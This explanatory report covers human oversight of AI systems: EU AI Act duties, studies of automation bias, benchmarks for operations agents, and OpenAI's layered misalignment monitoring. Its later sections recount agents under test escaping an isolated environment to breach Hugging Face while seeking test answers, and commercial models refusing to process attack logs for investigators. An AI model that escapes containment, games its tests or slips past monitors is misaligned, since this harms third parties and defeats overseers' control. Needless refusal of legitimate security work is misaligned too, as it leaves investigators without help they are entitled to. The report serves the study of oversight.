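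Pressing the stop button is also not always enough to reach a safe state. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but if a benefits office stops its system, claimants may go without money. To stop the system safely, the office needs staff who can process claims by hand, just as air traffic controllers needed a way to work without automatic flight plans.

### The provider designs and the deployer appoints

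The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells credit-scoring software might add an override button and a display of the factors behind each score. It might also tell banks to have someone review every refusal near the cut-off.

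The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the bank's duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case.

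The requirement for authority addresses part of the double bind that the Lion Air captain faced, but formal authority may not be enough. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers may leave a bad output alone if they have to file a report after every override and doubt that they can justify the override. A good override button from the provider and a well-trained officer appointed by the bank also don't help much if the officer has ninety seconds for each file. "Support" should include enough time, but the Act gives no figure.

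Both articles impose their duties on providers and deployers. A loan officer who misses an error has a role under the Act, but the bank is accountable to the regulator for making that role workable.

### A postponed deadline

Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. In 2025 the Commission proposed changes, known as the Digital Omnibus. In the proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, the Commission warned that implementation challenges could jeopardise key provisions. The EU adopted the changes in 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

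The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarified a grace period for systems already in use. Some older systems may therefore remain exempt from Article 14 after these dates.

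Guidance was still incomplete. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and consulted on them until 23 June, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Timeline Shifts*. The drafts cover who has to comply but not how well an overseer must perform. The Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, the law firm Steptoe reports. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14.

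Technical standards should eventually supply more of the detail. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues described that work as at an early stage and limited to a few general guidelines. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but a court could still find its oversight ineffective. Companies therefore need a way to tell whether their oversight works, whatever the standards contain.

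### Errors that set off no alarm

At the chemical plant, a separate switch warned the operator about the rising level. At the dairy, green product appeared about five minutes after a wrong decision. But a bank that refuses a reliable applicant never learns that the applicant would have repaid the loan, and an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Some people will appeal, but many lack the means or the knowledge to appeal.

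Most of the errors people discover are of the opposite kind, such as a loan that goes unpaid a year later. An overseer who learns only from these errors tends to become stricter, which leads to more of the errors nobody sees.

This also changes the time condition. A loan officer may have days before the bank sends its decision, far longer than a pilot or plant operator has to act. But the extra time helps only if something prompts the officer to look at the file again.

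Bias can be invisible in any single case. Suppose a bank's system approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Ten more women than men miss out, but no individual file shows which ten. The students who watched a simulated radar display had a similar problem with aircraft at the same altitude. Someone at the bank has to compare the totals, which an officer who reads one file at a time cannot do.

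The overseer also has to know what would count as unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that nobody can measure how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. Two possible standards are equal approval rates for men and women and equal treatment of applicants with the same income, and the same decision can meet one but not the other.

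### Ten thousand decisions

Even a fairly good overseer can make results worse when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 percent wrong. The overseer catches 70 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct decisions.

| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags the decision | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| Overseer lets it stand | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
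| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about one flag in eight is right. The overseer is much likelier to flag a wrong decision than a correct one, but there are 99 times as many correct ones. The value of the oversight therefore depends on what happens to the flags:

| What happens to a flagged decision | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|
| There is no oversight | 100 |
| The overseer reverses it | 525 |
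| A second reviewer, equally good, must agree before anyone reverses it | 76 |
| Somebody establishes the right answer | 30 |

The third row assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both have seen the same score. The last row is the best result but may not be achievable, because it would take 188 hours at 20 minutes per flag, and in some cases the right answer cannot be found.

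Asking the overseer to be more selective helps surprisingly little. This overseer's sensitivity, the signal detection measure of the ability to spot errors, is about 2.2. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an overseer using the best threshold for intervening would correct about 15 errors and create about seven new ones, leaving 92 wrong decisions instead of 100.

Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting in advance which outputs a person should review. If a tool picked out 1,000 suspicious decisions that included 90 of the errors, the original overseer would catch 63 and wrongly flag about 46. Reversing all the flagged decisions would leave 83 wrong, which is a modest improvement, and the overseer would have to review only a tenth of the decisions.

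Article 14 itself requires a second person in one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. With the error rates above, only nine of 100 false matches would get past both reviewers, although they would also reject almost 10 percent of the correct ones. That is a sensible trade if a false match could lead to an arrest. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do the most harm.

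### Green's critique

The best-known criticism of such rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policy documents, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight.

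Green finds the first group the easiest to evade. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can try to avoid the restriction by having someone approve every output without checking it.

The main objection to all three approaches is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

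Some of this evidence shows disagreement rather than error. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may give more weight to preventing new crimes. The racial disparity is harder to justify as a difference in values. Green also cites a study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so oversight is sometimes useful.

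Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. This closely resembles a moral crumple zone, because the investigators had done poor work but had not chosen the system.

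In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score serves no purpose unless it is allowed to change the sentence, and if it does, it needs to be accurate and fair in its own right.

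Green would keep human oversight, but within a system of "institutional oversight", in which a public agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The public then reviews the case, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. The demand for evidence is the most persuasive part, because a chemical company should not count an operator as a protection layer without testing the operator's response, and there is no obvious reason to ask less of a benefits office.

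### Overseers of biased recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to receive a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked people who had scored higher on the task or repaid more.

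About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

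The biased advice still affected the results. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, whichever AI they had. An algorithm's bias can therefore sway overseers somewhat even when they ignore much of its good advice.

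The payment scheme made the test harder because it rewarded participants for picking the best performers rather than for treating applicants fairly, but many workplaces have similar incentives. In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The European Commission (2025) concluded in a summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

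Other hiring research has found much more deference, as in Norton's (2026) *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and when candidates are equally qualified, following the AI is an easy way to break the tie. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave participants more reasons to disagree with the AI. How often people follow an AI in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often they will in another.

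### Doctors and a failing AI

Overseers also need to notice when a reliable system stops being reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but during the experiment it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten.

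The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since copying the AI would have given them a score of zero at the end. But they did worse with the failing AI than participants did unaided, and in the first block they did worse than the AI alone. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. Eighteen said so when asked directly about changes.

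Half of the participants had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This did not help, although Green had listed the technique as promising. In the last block, participants who diagnosed first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group had become less confident in their own diagnoses, though their unaided accuracy had not fallen, so they may have doubted their own judgment before doubting the AI's.

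A real malfunction may be subtler than this one, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more evidence than a recording provides. Still, each participant saw only ten cases at each level of reliability. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better able to detect such failures because they can track results across many patients. A hospital that compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses every week would not have to rely on one doctor's impression.

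People may also notice an error without fully correcting it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Teachers could see which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. Half of the teachers, chosen at random, were told that the suggested mark came from an AI, and the rest were told that it came from a colleague.

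When the suggested mark was too harsh and came from a colleague, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark. The AI label increased that gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22 percent, but the raw averages differed by only 0.20 points, so the effect may be smaller than estimated. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. A student who gets too low a mark from an AI may therefore be slightly less likely to have it fully corrected than one whose teacher made the same mistake.

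Evidence on remedies is mixed. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when a biased AI advised them. Pictures explaining the AI's output gave them no significant protection. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted, which gives some support to the clause on automation bias. But the Joint Research Centre's participants were also warned, and the biased AI still influenced them.

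### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but argue that people cannot settle whether oversight works until they agree on what would make it effective. They propose four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

| Condition | Meaning | How a recruiter might fail it | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Sees a score but not the application | 14(4)(a) and (c) |
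| Causal power | Being able to change the outcome | Managers ignore the recruiter's overrides | 14(4)(d) and (e), and 26(2) |
| Self-control | Being able to choose an action and carry it out | Is too exhausted to concentrate | 14(4)(b), (d) and (e), in part |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk | Has a target for filling posts quickly | None directly |

Operators mainly need epistemic access to detect and diagnose a problem, and they need causal power to act on it. Self-control matters at all three stages. Fitting intentions cover the willingness to act. The British staffing method assessed this willingness by asking whether operators feared a reprimand for shutting down the plant.

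On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An employer therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer for the result if it gave them no usable information or no real power to intervene. The hard cases concern self-control. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. This would excuse some of the inattention of someone in Rafaela Vasquez's job, but not the choice to stream a television show.

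The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", so a company cannot use them to determine whether it has met them. They are more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails. For example, a recruiter who both picks candidates and checks for unfairness has a conflict of roles that a clearer display would not remove. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with ideas from research on job design, on the grounds that people who find their work meaningful are more likely to want to do it well.

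*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds the condition that the errors must be detectable, which no overseer can ensure alone. It also takes into account the risks that human intervention introduces, such as the 495 false flags in the example above.

Signal detection theory helps in choosing between remedies. Langer and colleagues distinguish an overseer's sensitivity to errors from their response bias, the tendency to report an error on given evidence. Practice with faulty outputs might improve sensitivity. Requiring a report for every override would probably make people flag less without improving their ability to spot errors. A company that counts only overrides could not tell these effects apart, since the number can fall when overseers improve or when they become less willing to report errors.

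A company has to test its overseers to measure either quantity. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A company can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists and that staff have attended training. But a checklist cannot measure whether oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which is how the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight.

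The company could test an overseer by planting known errors among the real cases. If the overseer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 60 and 80 percent. Without planted errors, at the natural error rate of 1 percent, the overseer would have to review about 10,000 decisions for the company to learn as much, and the company would have to know which were wrong. Planted errors work best for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a missing zero in an applicant's income. To find a bias that appears only in the totals, the company has to analyse the decisions as a group.

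## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is harder to supervise than a credit-scoring system. The loan officer overseeing a credit-scoring system judges one output at a time, and nothing happens to the applicant until the bank sends its decision. An agent can take actions itself, such as running code or sending messages, and may take hundreds of actions to carry out one instruction. It also chooses the steps, so its supervisor has to judge a plan that can change as the agent works.

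Agents can also do the supervisor's work. Software companies are building agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in online services, and AI developers use AI models to watch other models.

### Agents that repair online services

A large online service consists of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one often appears as an error in another. For example, if an update gives an online shop's payment program the wrong address for its database, customers cannot pay and see an error on the website, even though the website itself is working properly.

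AIOpsLab, a test framework from Microsoft Research and several universities, sets up services like this one, introduces faults and measures how agents cope. *RIVA* (2026), a study that used the framework, lists four of its tasks:

| Task | Stage | What the agent would do at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Incident detection | Detection | Notice that failed payments have jumped |
| Localisation | Diagnosis | Trace the errors to the payment program |
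| Root-cause diagnosis | Diagnosis | Find the wrong database address |
| Mitigation | Action | Restore the previous settings |

AIOpsLab separates finding the faulty program from finding the cause of the fault, because an engineer can often act once the program is known. For example, an engineer who knows that the payment program is at fault can go back to yesterday's version without finding the bad address.

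Diagnosis is hard to score. According to *SREGym* (2026), another benchmark, some tests mark correct answers wrong because their wording doesn't match a fixed label. ITBench, which tests agents on a range of IT tasks, compares the answer with a detailed map of how the failure spread, which somebody has to prepare. *SREGym* has an AI model answer nine yes/no questions about each diagnosis, such as whether it names the component where the fault began rather than one the fault affected. It scores repair separately, with a check designed for each problem. At the shop, a restart that clears the error messages but leaves payments broken should fail that check.

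*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) focuses on diagnosis, with 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. It also examines the evidence an agent collected before answering. This is useful because an agent that guesses the right cause in a test may guess wrong in a real outage.

Repair appears to be the weakest stage. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tested ten methods, with two underlying models, on a service that kept running while faults overlapped and noisy alerts came in. The best score was 41.3 out of 100. Agents often grouped related alerts correctly and located the fault, but as the load increased, they rarely turned the diagnosis into a timely repair.

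This is the reverse of what Stauffer and colleagues reported for process plants, where operators mostly failed at detection and diagnosis. Part of the difference may come from the word "timely", because an agent that diagnoses a fault too slowly will also repair it too late, and a benchmark may then record a failure of repair. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) concludes from AIOpsLab that the main bottleneck is interpreting the data, since agents given the same data differ widely in how well they diagnose faults. The *SRE-Marathon* results date from September 2026, and newer models may already do better.

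### When a person approves the repair

If agents are better at diagnosis than at repair, an obvious arrangement is for the agent to investigate and propose a repair, and for an engineer to approve it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, supports a cautious version of this, recommending that an agent be given more authority only after tests at the new level show that the service recovers and the side effects are acceptable. Under that rule, a good record of diagnosing faults would not be enough to let an agent restart a payment system unsupervised.

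Approval takes time, and the service stays broken while the agent waits. Approval is worth the wait if

*share of proposals that are wrong × share of those the engineer catches × cost of a wrong repair > cost of waiting*

Suppose the shop loses £1,000 a minute and the engineer needs ten minutes to get to a computer, read the proposal and decide. Waiting then costs £10,000 per incident. If one proposal in ten is wrong and a wrong repair costs £200,000, the engineer has to catch more than half of the wrong ones to justify the delay. If the shop can undo a wrong repair for £20,000, approval costs more than it saves, even if the engineer catches every wrong proposal. An operations team would therefore do better to require approval for repairs that are hard to reverse than for all of them.

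The engineer also needs something to add to the agent's diagnosis. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary is in the same position as the dairy operator with the milk sensor, and will usually do best by agreeing. An engineer can contribute more by checking the evidence behind the diagnosis, or by knowing things that are not in the monitoring data. For example, the engineer may know that the shop's biggest sale of the year starts in five minutes, which makes it a bad time for a restart. Somebody also has to decide how much risk to customers' data is acceptable to restore payments sooner.

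### From approving to interrupting

The best data on how people supervise agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can choose to have every action approved automatically. They can also interrupt the agent during a "turn", which lasts from when it starts working until it stops.

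| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action.

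The data fit this interpretation but do not prove that the oversight works. Nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to notice, so the interruption rate does not measure how reliably users catch mistakes. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32 percent of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent they already had enough help to carry on alone. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

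Watching also changes the time condition, because an agent that does not wait for approval keeps acting while the user thinks. If it acts every three seconds and the user needs 20 seconds to spot a mistake and press stop, it will take six more actions before it stops. This hardly matters if they are edits to files that the user can restore, but matters a great deal if one of them deletes a customer database.

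Most agent turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. People in the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited could not keep an effective watch for that long, so users who give an agent a 45-minute task will probably do something else and check the result at the end.

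People who have to click "OK" every few steps stop reading what they are approving, a problem the software developer Simon Willison calls confirmation fatigue. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, highlights a 93 percent approval rate in a discussion of agents' permissions. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

Claude Code's "auto mode" is an alternative to asking people to approve every few steps. Willison accepts that it is better, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases. A user might tolerate that failure rate for changes that are easy to undo.

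The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Only 11 percent of stops were requests for approval before an action. These stops don't help when the agent is confidently wrong, and a level 3 car's request for the driver to take over has the same limit.

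Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and could not see any checks that customers carried out later.

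### AI monitors

A company that runs many agents at once cannot have a person watch each of them. Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI was using one of its own models to look for misbehaviour by its coding agents. By October the company had a larger system, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides into four automated layers and a human response:

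1. Probes read signals from inside the model while it works.
2. A second model reviews what the agent is doing.
3. An investigative agent examines suspicious cases.
4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People respond.

The early layers have to use little computing power because they cover so much activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system as it stood in August. Probes run on every fragment of text the model produces and pass possible problems to slower investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or destructive behaviour. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

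A problem that one of these layers misses may never reach the next, so they do not back one another up as the protection layers at a chemical plant do. If each of four layers passes on 95 percent of the real problems it receives, only about 81 percent (0.95⁴) reach a person. The later layers reduce the number of false alarms people see but cannot recover problems the first layer missed. OpenAI therefore needs its audits of ordinary traffic, which it carries out alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The tests serve the same purpose as planting known errors among a loan officer's files.

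The number of flags is a poor measure of how well an agent behaves, because it also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor is worse at spotting Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, part of that drop reflects missed misbehaviour rather than better behaviour.

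OpenAI also uses a model to detect and diagnose problems from users' reactions in past conversations, including problems the users themselves had not noticed. Users therefore contribute to detection, although supervising the system is not their job.

Under the August rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because an unfinished diagnosis leads to a pause rather than more waiting. UN Regulation 157 takes a similar approach to drivers who do not respond, except that the car stops by itself, while OpenAI's staff still have to act. They must also be willing to pause an expensive training run that may turn out to be harmless. The British staffing method checks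 for this kind of willingness in plant operators.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI wrote these rules after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in what should have been an isolated environment, and the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

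| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and responded to an attack by an unknown AI agent system |
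| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, stops the test and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems first, with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that a pattern among them revealed the intrusion. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The staff first tried commercial models, but these refused to process the attack records because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They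 then switched to an openly available model on their own computers. Discovering such a refusal during an emergency takes time away from diagnosis, so Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model ready beforehand.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack about a day after the alert on 19 July, but 23 days after an earlier alert on 27 June. Measuring from the July alert makes the company's diagnosis look faster, although the June activity was a separate event and stopping that test might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

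In June the staff had already identified which test the activity came from, but they misjudged how serious it was and so made the wrong decision about whether to stop. Under the August rule, if the same team had been paged and the monitoring system had classed the alert as critical, the default would have been to pause the test. The team should then have paused it, because the activity was real and so nobody could have shown that the alert was false.

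Hugging Face could see the attack, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and it did not know that they were attacking another company. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had removed the agents from its own systems before the two companies made contact. Hugging Face could not have them switched off because it did not know who was running them. Air traffic controllers and engineers have a similar problem when only one group can see a fault, but they at least know whom to call. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, and five days passed between its announcement and OpenAI's, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out.

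The agents' speed limits what even a good response rule can achieve. Fortune (2026) puts the total at about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Over roughly two and a half days, that is almost 300 an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In that hour, agents working at the same rate could take nearly 300 more actions before anyone paused them. A one-hour response would still have been far better than one that came a week after the attack ended, but for the most dangerous actions, the monitoring system would have to pause the agents itself.

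### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to provide details of all the incidents.

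The state relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on a specific duty to supervise agents. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer separately, the total could be far larger. Bonta also wants the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. Those changes could affect its testing much more than the penalties would.

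After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. California sued the organisations but not the on-call staff who advised against stopping the test in June. That better matches who had control, because the company decided what to test, how to isolate it, which activity to monitor and what staff should do after an alert. Until August, by its own account, the company did not monitor all training and testing in which models used tools.

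OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other developers have the same problem, the state has reason to examine them too, but this is a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI had warnings in June and kept testing.
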